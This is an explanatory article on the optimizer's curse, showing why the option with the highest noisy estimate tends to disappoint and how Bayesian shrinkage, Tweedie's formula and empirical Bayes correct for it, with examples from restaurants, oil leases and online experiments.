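# How AI agents can correct for overestimating the actions they choose

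## Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

An agent choosing between options, whether a shopper, an investment committee or a planning program, commonly estimates the value of each and takes the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. The chosen option therefore tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the agent has no general bias towards optimism. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that their own field, decision analysis, had not properly understood it. The effect matters for artificial agents because they constantly choose this way, often among far more options than a person would consider. Researchers who build learning algorithms separately found a version of it, known as maximization bias.

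Suppose a diner chooses between three restaurants by their average ratings on a review site. Each rating is a value estimate, which is an agent's estimate of how good an option will turn out to be. A restaurant's true value is the rating it would have if everyone who ever ate there left a review. Only a few people do, and they may have been lucky or unlucky with what they ordered, so the rating can differ from the true value. The random part of that difference is noise. The estimates are unbiased if the noise averages out to zero, so that a restaurant with a true value of 4.0 stars would show 4.0 on average across many small groups of reviewers.

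Suppose now that all three restaurants are truly worth 4.0 stars, and that the site shows 3.8, 4.1 and 4.3. The diner goes to the third, expects 4.3 and gets 4.0. The disappointment, meaning the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value, is 0.3 stars. (A single meal can be better or worse than the restaurant's usual standard, but that evens out over many dinners.) This happens even though nobody has inflated the rating. If the diner had chosen the third restaurant before looking at the site, its rating would have been too low as often as too high, and the average disappointment over many such evenings would have been zero. But the diner chooses the restaurant with the highest rating, and that rating is too high much more often than too low.

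Forecasts are calibrated when they match outcomes on average. The diner's forecasts are calibrated for each restaurant taken alone, but they are too high on average for the dinners the diner eats. An agent is calibrated after choosing when its average disappointment over the options it chooses is zero, which unbiased estimates do not guarantee.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all truly worth exactly 0. Each estimate carries independent noise that follows the normal bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. For noise of any other size, the average disappointment with three equally good options is 85 percent of the standard deviation. If the noise in the restaurant ratings has a standard deviation of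 0.3 stars, the top rating will average about 4.26. The average disappointment is so far from zero because the highest estimate falls below the true value only when all three estimates do, which happens one time in eight.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a slowing rate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's figures, which are 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a passage in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that the blogger lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

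The general result holds even when the noise is not bell-shaped and the options are not equally good, because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. For example, suppose two options are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. There are four equally likely cases, and in three of them at least one estimate is too high. The higher estimate is therefore 1 in three cases and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5, while each estimate alone averages 0.

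For the general proof, write μ₁, …, μₙ for the true values, V₁, …, Vₙ for the unbiased estimates, and i\* for the option with the highest estimate. The highest estimate can never be lower than the estimate of the option that is truly best. So its average cannot be lower than the average estimate of the truly best option, and because the estimates are unbiased, that average is the largest true value, max μ. The option the agent actually takes is worth max μ at most. Hence

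E[V_i\*] ≥ max μ ≥ E[μ_i\*],

where E stands for the average over the noise, and the average disappointment E[V_i\* − μ_i\*] cannot be negative. It is above zero whenever noise can sometimes lift another option's estimate over that of the truly best one. Ben-Haim proves the theorem in two lines along this route, for any fixed set of true values.

The two inequalities also split the disappointment into two parts. The first is the gap between the average highest estimate and the best true value. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies this gap mathematically under the name "selection premium". The second is the gap between the best true value and the average true value of what the agent chose, which is the loss from sometimes choosing wrongly. With three equally good options, no choice can be wrong, so the second part is zero and the whole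 0.85 is selection premium.

All this assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't in practice. Smith and Winkler describe several plans for developing one oil field that all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good. In the example with two options, if the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment drops from 0.5 to zero. If the errors always move in opposite directions, it rises to 1, because one estimate is always too high. Smith and Winkler expect errors to be positively correlated in most cases, so figures that assume independent errors will tend to overstate the problem.

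Differences in true value reduce the disappointment as well. Smith and Winkler gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, kept the noise at a standard deviation of 1, and increased the separation Δ. The figures in their 2006 article were wrong, because of an error in the simulation which a reader, Tim Nieman, brought to their attention. Anyone who cites the article should take the numbers from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), some of which are these:

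| Separation Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the options lie one standard deviation of noise apart, the agent overestimates its chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original article. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions, but the original figure was small enough for an agent to almost ignore. With the corrected figures, the disappointment becomes negligible only when the options are so far apart that the agent hardly ever picks the wrong one.

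### Wrong forecasts and wrong choices

An agent can overestimate the option it chooses and still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of the decision's value. If an agent lowered all its estimates by the same amount, its forecasts would change but its ranking of the options would not. An agent that ranked the options the same way without estimating their values would make the same choices and never be disappointed.

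The corrected table shows that choosing the option with the highest estimate can work well despite the bias. At a separation of 1, the agent overestimates its chosen option by 0.54 on average, but it finds the best option 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick. Even if every mistake landed on the worst option, the agent would obtain 0.46 on average, while random choice obtains 0. As long as the noise is equally large for every option and the errors are independent, a better option is always more likely than a worse one to have the highest estimate, so the optimizer's curse is not ordinarily a reason to optimize less.

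The inflated forecast can still do harm when a later decision relies on it. Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance determines the decision maker's situation, and the decision maker then picks one of two options. Picking the option with the higher estimated payoff in each situation is sensible, but using those same estimates to calculate the value of the whole tree gives too high an answer, and someone deciding whether to enter the tree would pay too much. Similarly, suppose a program compares thirty plans, all truly worth 0, using estimates with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 2. If carrying out a plan costs 1, the program will go ahead and lose 1, even though no other plan on the list was better.

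When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the option with the highest estimate can mean passing up a better one. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with its true number of coins plus an error, which is the roll of one die minus the roll of another. For the first box the dice have only one side, so its label of 50 is exact. For the other nine the dice have twenty sides, and the labels run from 36 to 60, though each box holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets 15 fewer coins than the number on the label, and 5 fewer than the first box holds.

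This result is typical. If we repeat the procedure with the same contents, at least one of the nine noisy boxes will have a label above 50 more than nine times in ten. Taking the highest label therefore finds the best box less often than picking at random, which succeeds one time in ten. So choosing the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random when there are many poor options with noisy estimates and a good option with a precise one.

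*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* shows the same result in a simulation where a searcher looks for the highest point of a curve. Part of the curve is much harder to measure than the rest. Points there with large upward errors beat points near the real maximum, while points with large downward errors aren't chosen, so they don't offset the upward errors. The results of 1,000 simulated searches fell into two groups, and in one of them the searcher completely missed the maximum.

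### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea predates its name. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil firms had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their reasoning. Several firms bid for the same tract, which is worth about the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the firm with the highest one will tend to bid the most and win. Here competition selects among several bidders' estimates of one object, whereas Smith and Winkler's decision maker selects alone, using estimates of many objects. The mathematics is much the same. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) formalized the engineers' hypothesis in a model that supported it and extended it well beyond oil and gas.

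Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse, a stronger one in which the winner loses money and a milder one in which the winner gets less than it estimated. The evidence from the Gulf is better for the milder form. Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found that 62 percent were dry and only 22 percent were profitable, with an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. Hendricks and colleagues analysed the same sales under different assumptions about discounting and prices. They found that the firms made a profit overall, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

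By the mid-1970s economists had noticed the same pattern inside single companies, without rival bidders. Financial officers complained that revenue forecasts for the projects they approved were consistently too high. Rasmusen (1992) explains this as regression to the mean. If estimates of profitability contain error, even unbiased error, a project with an unusually high estimate will probably turn out closer to average. In 1984 Harrison and March named the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler adopted in their general treatment. Gelman, Rogard and Lu independently reached much of the same analysis and published it in 2007.

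### What it means to expect disappointment

Smith and Winkler write that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed on average. If an agent knows that its chosen options fall short of their estimates by 0.85 on average but still forecasts the full estimate, it holds two contradictory forecasts. It can correct this by subtracting 0.85 from the chosen option's estimate. Individual outcomes will still be above or below the new forecast, but the average disappointment will be zero.

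The agent should therefore aim for an average surprise of zero, and it can also miss that target by forecasting too low. The right amount to subtract depends on how far apart the true values are, which the agent does not know. If it subtracts 0.85 when the true values lie 1 apart and the correct amount is 0.54, its results will beat its forecasts by 0.31 on average. The agent is then no better calibrated than before, and it may turn down options that were worth taking. From the outside, it is hard to tell this excessive pessimism from a proper correction. Rasmusen argues that managers who correct rationally for error will look overcautious, because they refuse projects that seem clearly profitable on paper but would in fact only break even.

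An agent can also be calibrated after choosing and still choose badly. If it has unbiased estimates and picks options at random, its forecasts are right on average because its choices don't depend on the errors. Subtracting a fixed amount from the winning estimate also makes the forecast right on average, but doesn't change the choice. In the gold coins example, an agent that corrected its forecast only after choosing could lower it from 60 to 45 and still have chosen the wrong box. To choose better, an agent has to correct every estimate before comparing them, and correct noisy estimates more than precise ones, as Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy does.

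## Shrinking estimates towards a prior

The diner in the restaurant example ignored what restaurants are generally like. Suppose true values in the town average 4.0 stars with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise in a rating also has a standard deviation of 0.3. A rating of 4.3 could come from a restaurant truly worth 4.3 whose reviewers had ordinary luck, or from a 4.0 restaurant whose reviewers were lucky. These explanations are equally plausible, and the best forecast is halfway between them, at 4.15. If the restaurant has only a quarter as many reviews, the noise doubles to 0.6 stars and the best forecast drops to 4.06. This adjustment is called shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards the average of the true values, and moves noisier estimates further.

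Smith and Winkler turn the idea into a procedure, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The agent first states a prior, its beliefs about the spread of true values before it sees any estimates. It also states how noisy each estimate is. Once it has the estimates, it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, to calculate each option's posterior mean, which is the option's average value given the prior and all the estimates. The agent chooses the option with the highest posterior mean and reports that mean as its forecast.

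The calculation is simple when the true values and the noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and the options are independent of one another. Let the prior have mean m and variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ², where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. The posterior mean of an option with estimate V is

m + s(V − m), where s = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor s is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the agent keeps. It is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half, for the restaurant with many reviews, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or one fifth, for the restaurant with few. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the bell curve of the prior by the bell curve of the noise. The product is another bell curve, centred on the average of m and V weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance.

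### Why the average disappointment becomes zero

If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the agent halves every estimate. Whenever it sees the estimates 2.0, 0.4 and −1.0, it shrinks them to 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, chooses the first option, and forecasts 1.0. That option's true value varies between occasions but averages 1.0, because 1.0 is its posterior mean, so the average disappointment on these occasions is zero. The same is true of every other set of estimates the agent might see, so the average disappointment over all occasions is also zero.

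In symbols, let V now stand for the whole list of estimates, let Mᵢ = E[μᵢ | V] be the posterior mean of option i, and let i\* be the chosen option. Anyone who knows V also knows i\*, so

E[M_i\* − μ_i\* | V] = M_i\* − E[μ_i\* | V] = 0,

and averaging over V leaves zero. The proof does not require bell curves, equal noise or independent errors. It does not even require a sensible choice, since an agent that always took the option with the lowest posterior mean would also be calibrated after choosing. Taking the highest is what makes the choice good. For any given set of estimates, no other option has a higher average true value. The procedure thus corrects the forecast and gives the best choice available, provided that the agent has the right prior and the right noise. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the guarantee fails if the agent's prior differs from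 the true one.

This is consistent with the theorem that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment, because that theorem holds the true values fixed and averages over the noise. Smith and Winkler write, in a passage that a reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, that the key issue is "proper conditioning". When the agent decides, it knows the estimates but not the true values, so it should average over the true values that are compatible with those estimates.

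Shrunk estimates are biased if we hold the true values fixed. A restaurant truly worth 4.6 stars will get an average forecast of 4.3. If three options are all worth 0, the agent that halves its estimates will forecast 0.42 on average and get 0. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it will forecast about 1.5 on average and get about 2.9. The errors cancel only when averaged over all the cases that the prior describes.

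Suppose the three true values actually come from the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise again has variance 1. The raw estimates then have a variance of 2, and the highest of the three averages 1.20, while the true value of that option averages 0.60. An agent that takes its estimates at face value therefore overestimates its chosen option by 0.60 on average. An agent that shrinks them forecasts 0.60 on average, which matches the option's average true value.

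Both agents make the same choice, because halving all three estimates doesn't change their order. The best of the three true values averages 0.85, so each agent loses an average of 0.25 by sometimes choosing the wrong option. Shrinkage improves the forecast without changing the choice when all estimates are equally noisy and all options share one prior.

### When the choice changes

Shrinkage can change which action ranks highest when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Action A has a reading of 3 with a noise variance of 4, so its shrinkage factor is one fifth and its posterior mean is 0.6. Action B has a reading of 2 with a noise variance of 1, so its factor is one half and its posterior mean is 1.0. An agent that compares raw readings takes A, expects 3 and gets 0.6 on average. If it shrinks only the estimate for the action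 it chose, it correctly forecasts 0.6 but still gives up an average of 0.4 by not taking B. A would be the better choice only if its reading exceeded 5.

These two readings make a striking case, and the average gain is smaller. The table gives averages over many pairs of options, one measured as noisily as A and the other as precisely as B:

| Method | Average forecast | Average true value obtained |
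|---|---|---|
| Choose and forecast with raw estimates | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Choose with raw estimates, then shrink the winner | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shrink both estimates, then choose | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Shrinkage removes a forecasting error of about 0.75 and improves the choice by about 0.03. The choice can improve much more when a precise estimate competes with many noisy ones, as in the gold coins example. If the player believes that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the noisy label of 60 shrinks to an estimate of about 49. The estimate for the box with the exact label stays at 50, so the player correctly chooses that box.

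Shrinkage also raises estimates that lie below the prior mean. If the readings for A and B were −3 and −2, the posterior means would be −0.6 and −1.0, and the agent should choose A, the noisier option. A rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, as pessimistic planning does, would lower A's estimate further.

### When very high estimates are less impressive

If the agent doesn't know how noisy each estimate is, a very high estimate is evidence both that the option is good and that the estimate is unreliable. Suppose that half of all options have a noise variance of 1, the other half have a noise variance of 25, and the agent cannot tell which are which. With the same prior as before, the posterior mean is 0.38 for an estimate of 1, 0.62 for 2, 0.55 for 3, 0.31 for 4 and 0.22 for 5. An option with an estimate of 2 is therefore a better choice than one with an estimate of 4. Reliable estimates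 are hardly ever as high as 4, so an estimate of 4 has only an 8 percent chance of being reliable.

Denrell and Liu (2012) found this kind of result in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, using simulated agents whose success depended partly on skill and partly on luck. In one of their models, each success made further success more likely, and the agents with the most successes were less skilled on average than agents with somewhat fewer. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that agents in the model differ less in merit than in how strongly their early luck compounds. The top places therefore go mainly to agents whose luck compounded most, and the "second best" have the highest expected merit.

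Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45, on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a study of 49,000 Swedish men that compared scores on a military cognitive test with later earnings. Scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor and then levelled off, with a slight fall at the very top. The Swedish result is weaker support because it is mostly a plateau and the test measures only part of what makes someone good at a job.

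The shape of the noise matters too. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and an amount of luck that never changed. Each period, they replaced the worst-performing 10 percent of firms. With normally distributed luck, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. With luck from a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are fairly common, the share rose from 50 percent at first, then fell nearly back to that level. The firms that survived longest had such extreme results that only luck could explain them. When the researchers redrew every firm's luck each period, the share of highly skilled firms rose under both distributions.

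An agent in these situations can't use a single shrinkage factor, because it would always rank an estimate of 4 above an estimate of 2. The general procedure still works if the agent includes its uncertainty about the noise when it applies Bayes' rule.

### Why the agent should shrink only once

An agent that has shrunk all its estimates can pick the highest without reintroducing the original bias, as the proof above shows. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem. But each posterior mean is already conditioned on all the original estimates, and those estimates determine which posterior mean is highest, so knowing which action was chosen adds no evidence.

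The statistician Philip Dawid made this point in 1994. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) reports his reasoning that a Bayesian's beliefs about an option already take all the data into account, so they do not depend on whether someone picked the option beforehand or because of its results. This looks paradoxical because frequentist statistics, which judges methods by how they perform over repeated samples, generally requires a correction for selection. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, calls immunity to selection the traditional Bayesian position but adds that the matter is not so clear-cut.

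Senn illustrated the result with a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true values with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4 to get the estimates, so the shrinkage factor should be 0.2. He kept one option at random in half of the runs and the option with the highest estimate in the other half. For each unit increase in the estimate, the true value rose by an average of 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the highest ones, a difference he attributes to chance. The estimates were larger in the second group, but an estimate of a given size corresponded to the same average true value in both.

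The shrinkage factor is the same for the best of a thousand options as for an option considered alone. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that when the prior treats options as independent, one option provides no information about another. An agent with a fully specified prior already knows the population the options come from, so seeing more of them teaches it nothing about any particular one. The size of the correction still grows with the number of options, because the highest estimate grows. With both variances equal to 1, the highest of three estimates averages 1.20 and shrinkage lowers it by 0.60, while the highest of ten averages 2.18 and shrinkage lowers it by 1.09.

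Shrinking a second time is therefore an error. In the three-option example, an agent that halved its estimates twice would forecast 0.30 and get 0.60. Shrinking twice can also make the agent choose a worse option. Suppose reading A is 6 instead of 3, so its posterior mean is 1.2, which is higher than B's 1.0. If the agent applies each shrinkage factor again, A falls to 0.24 and B to 0.5, so the agent picks B even though A is better.

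### When options have something in common

Options often resemble one another, and the agent must then use all the estimates to value each one. Senn considers drug compounds from a single chemical class, which may be good or bad as a whole. His prior has two layers, one for the class average and one for how the compounds vary around it. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, and Gelman notes that his own article and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

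Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.5. The best of five compounds in the same class measures 3, and the other four average 1. If the compounds were unrelated, the posterior mean of the best one would be 2.0. If three quarters of the prior variance lies between classes, Senn's formula gives 1.78, because its relatives' mediocre results suggest that its high measurement was partly luck. If only a quarter lies between classes, the formula gives 2.08, because the relatives still did better than the prior mean. Given these measurements, the posterior mean is the same in each case whether or not the agent picked the compound for having the highest one.

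An agent that shrinks each estimate separately will overestimate the compound it chooses when the compounds are related. Suppose ten compounds belong to the same class, the noise variance is 4, and the prior variance is 1, half of which lies between classes. If the agent keeps a fifth of each estimate, it will forecast 0.65 on average for the compound it chooses and get 0.36. Keeping a fifth is correct for a compound picked at random, but noise accounts for more of the highest estimate's lead over others in the same class.

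Shared errors have the opposite effect. In the oil field example, the estimated value of every plan depends on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. Suppose two plans have independent true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only noise is a shared error with variance 1. The estimates are 3 and 1. Because both contain the same error, the difference of 2 between them is exact, and only their average is uncertain. The agent should keep the whole difference but only a third of the average, which gives 1.67 and −0.33. If it treats the errors as independent, it halves both estimates, to 1.5 and 0.5. Over many such choices, this corrects too much, and the agent forecasts an average value of 0.28 for the plan it chooses but gets 0.56.

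In this example, the agent ranks the plans correctly whether or not it allows for the shared error. But when some plans depend more on the oil estimate than others, allowing for the error can also change the ranking.

### Tweedie's formula

All these calculations begin with a prior. If the agent has a great many estimates, it can find the posterior means without stating one, by looking at how the estimates themselves are distributed. The method rests on a formula that Robbins first reported in 1956 and that Bradley Efron examined in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). For normal noise with variance σ², the posterior mean of an option with estimate V is

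E[μ | V] = V + σ² × (slope of log p at V),

where p(V) is the density of the estimates, meaning how common estimates near V are. If p is falling at V, there are more options with estimates just below V than just above it. An option at V is then more likely to have come up from below through good luck than down from above through bad luck, so the formula lowers its estimate. Where p is flat, it makes no correction, and where p is rising, it raises the estimate.

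The density p(V) is an average, over the prior, of bell curves centred on the possible true values μ. The slope of each bell curve at V is its height times (μ − V)/σ². Averaging these slopes over the prior gives p′(V) = p(V) × (E[μ | V] − V)/σ², and rearranging gives the formula. If the prior is normal with mean 0, the slope of log p is −V/(τ² + σ²), so the posterior mean is V × τ²/(τ² + σ²), as before.

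Geneticists who search the genome for variants linked to a trait overestimate the effects of the variants that stand out, and they use the formula to correct this. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method by Ferguson and colleagues that puts all the effects on a common scale, sorts them into bins of equal width to estimate the density, and adjusts each effect by the slope. Another common correction adjusts each variant without using data from the others. An agent that had scored thousands of options with equally noisy estimates could use Ferguson's method. It would be least accurate for the highest estimates, because they have few neighbours and the slope there is hard to measure.

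## Where the prior comes from, and what a wrong one does

The agents in the examples so far knew how widely true values were spread. A real agent sees only estimates, so it has to infer the spread from them. If it has many estimates and knows how noisy each one is, it can estimate the prior variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates. This works because the variance of the estimates is, on average, the variance of the true values plus the noise variance. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from data. Tweedie's formula is also an empirical Bayes method.

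In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) apply a simple version to experiments that compare several treatments. They use the average of all the estimates as the prior mean and find the prior variance by subtraction. Suppose the diner does the same with six restaurants. Restaurants 1 and 3 have few reviews, so the noise in their ratings has a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, compared with 0.2 for the others.

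| Restaurant | Rating | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.16 | 1/3 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.04 | 2/3 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.16 | 1/3 | 3.93 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 2/3 | 3.87 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 2/3 | 3.87 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.04 | 2/3 | 3.73 |

The ratings average 4.0. Their squared distances from 4.0 add up to 0.80, and dividing by five (one fewer than the number of restaurants) gives a variance of 0.16. Subtracting the average noise variance, 0.08, leaves a prior variance of 0.08. The shrinkage factor is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or one third, for the restaurants with few reviews, and 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds, for the rest. After shrinkage, restaurant 2 has a higher estimate than restaurant 1, so the diner's choice changes as well as the forecast.

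With only six ratings, the estimated prior variance of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.1, so another six restaurants from the same town could easily have given 0.2 or zero. When the subtraction gives a negative number, the diner sets the prior variance to zero and treats every restaurant as average. With only two options, equally good and equally noisy, the subtraction gives a negative number 68 percent of the time. Shrinking with the estimated variance in that case reduces the average disappointment from 0.56 standard deviations of noise to 0.18. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinking towards the overall average can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

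Empirical Bayes treats the estimated prior variance as certain. A hierarchical model can account for uncertainty about it by putting a prior on the prior variance. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the prior mean is 0, and the agent thinks the prior variance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4. It should keep a fifth of each estimate if the variance is 0.25 and four fifths if it is 4. If the agent then sees estimates of 2.0, 0.4 and −1.0, which are fairly close together, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the smaller variance to 63 percent. The agent keeps 0.63 × 0.2 + 0.37 × 0.8, or 42 percent, of each estimate. With thirty estimates, it would usually be almost certain which variance was right.

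### The cost of a wrong prior

Consider again three options whose true values have variance 1, with noise of variance 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20 and the agent should keep half of it. If the agent has the wrong prior variance, it keeps the wrong share:

| Believed prior variance | Share kept | Average forecast | Average true value | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
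| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| No shrinkage | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that believes the variance is 4 expects large differences between options, so it trusts a high estimate too much. If it believes the variance is 0.25, it attributes too much of a high estimate to luck, and the option it chooses turns out better than it expected on average. The average disappointment equals the error in the share of the estimate the agent keeps, multiplied by the average highest estimate, so it grows with the number of options. With ten options, an agent that believes the variance is 4 has an average disappointment of 0.65 instead of 0.36.

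*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that priors are usually too wide, because people choose a wide prior to express ignorance. If so, Bayesian agents will usually remain somewhat disappointed. The post recommends a hierarchical prior, following Smith and Winkler.

All four agents in the table choose the same option, but a wrong prior can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are noisier than others. In the earlier example, action A has a reading of 3 and a noise variance of 4, while action B has a reading of 2 and a noise variance of 1. The correct posterior means are 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. An agent that believes the prior variance is more than 5 will rank A first and lose 0.4 on average. A prior mean that is too high has a similar effect, because the agent gives the prior more weight when an estimate is noisier. If the agent believes the mean is 1.5 instead of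 0, it picks A because its forecast rises to 1.8 for A but only to 1.75 for B.

### Evidence from online experiments

Technology companies have good data for estimating a prior because they run thousands of A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users see a new version of a product and others see the old one. They launch the changes that do well and often use the same results to report how much the launches gained. The optimizer's curse applies here too, with a launch threshold in place of a maximum. A change that barely works passes the threshold only when luck helps it, so the launched changes look better than they are.

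Researchers at Meta designed a correction for this, described in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026). They set the prior mean to zero, since most changes do little, and choose the prior variance τ² that makes the results of a set of past experiments most likely. Using τ² for every experiment would shrink all equally noisy results by the same proportion, which would be a mistake if a few changes have far larger effects than a bell curve predicts. The researchers therefore give each experiment its own prior variance, (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the measured effect.

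If τ² and the noise variance are both 1, hybrid shrinkage reduces a measured effect of 1 to 0.33, an effect of 2 to 1.11, an effect of 4 to 3.24 and an effect of 10 to 9.62. Ordinary shrinkage would halve all of them. Hybrid shrinkage never subtracts more than 0.9 here, and it subtracts almost nothing from enormous effects. When the bell curve is correct, hybrid shrinkage does only slightly worse than ordinary shrinkage. In the three-option example, it would leave an average disappointment of about 0.05, compared with 0.60 for raw estimates.

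The method attributes extreme results to extreme changes. Denrell and Liu's simulated agents need the opposite treatment, because their most extreme results came mainly from luck. The right treatment depends on whether the agent can measure its noise. Meta can do so from the variation between users, which gives it reason to believe a result too extreme for that noise to produce.

Mudd and colleagues tested the method in simulations where only statistically significant results counted as launches. With the right prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias completely, while the raw estimates of launched changes were too high on average. The researchers then broke the assumptions in three ways:

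- **Wrong mean.** They kept the prior mean at zero while raising the true average effect. Ordinary shrinkage became steadily worse. Hybrid shrinkage held up better, though ordinary shrinkage was still preferable when the error was small.
- **Heavy tails.** They drew true effects from a distribution in which very large values are more common. In the most extreme cases ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, while hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates throughout.
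- **Hidden selection.** They launched changes that did well on two measures but corrected for only one. When the two measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage corrected far too much. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias, but its uncertainty intervals were wider than necessary and its squared error was larger.

The evidence from real experiments is more limited. Meta had run 167 experiments twice, with different users the second time, so the researchers could compare each first estimate with the repeat. The average absolute error was 0.128 percentage points for raw estimates, 0.112 for ordinary shrinkage and 0.101 for hybrid shrinkage. An earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues' *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), also reports the intervals' coverage, which is how often they contained the result they should have. Coverage was 92 percent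 for raw estimates and 91 percent for both kinds of shrinkage, against a target of 90 percent, so the uncorrected intervals were already sound in this sample. Shrinkage made forecasts more accurate here, but absolute error counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so the comparison doesn't show how far Meta had overestimated the changes it launched.

Even with a good prior, a company can overestimate effects if it throws away results. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a team that tests a single change repeatedly and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed. Shrinkage is not enough in this case, and the team must model the selection explicitly.

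### Different corrections for different aims

Berman and colleagues point out that people who correct for the curse may want to know what the chosen option will deliver, what the best option is worth, or which option is best. The error on the first aim is the disappointment, the error on the second is the selection premium, and the error on the third is the loss from choosing wrongly, which they call regret. The general proof split the disappointment into the other two errors. A correction that removes one of the three need not remove the others.

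They simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 people, running each setting 20,000 times. One method they tried was cross-fitting, which chooses a treatment with half of the data, values it with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Another was the bootstrap, which estimates the bias by repeatedly resampling the data and making the choice again. For average error, they recommend the following, where the gap between treatments is a fraction of the standard deviation of individual outcomes:

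| Aim | No gap | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Value the best option | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Choose the best option | Any method | No correction | No correction |

Splitting the data improves the forecast but makes the experimenter more likely to choose the worse treatment. With twenty people per treatment and a gap of 0.5, their formula implies that an experimenter picks the worse treatment 6 percent of the time when choosing with all the data and 13 percent of the time when choosing with half. Removing bias also tends to make an estimate more variable, so after the correction a company may no longer be able to tell whether a new version beats a well-tested old one.

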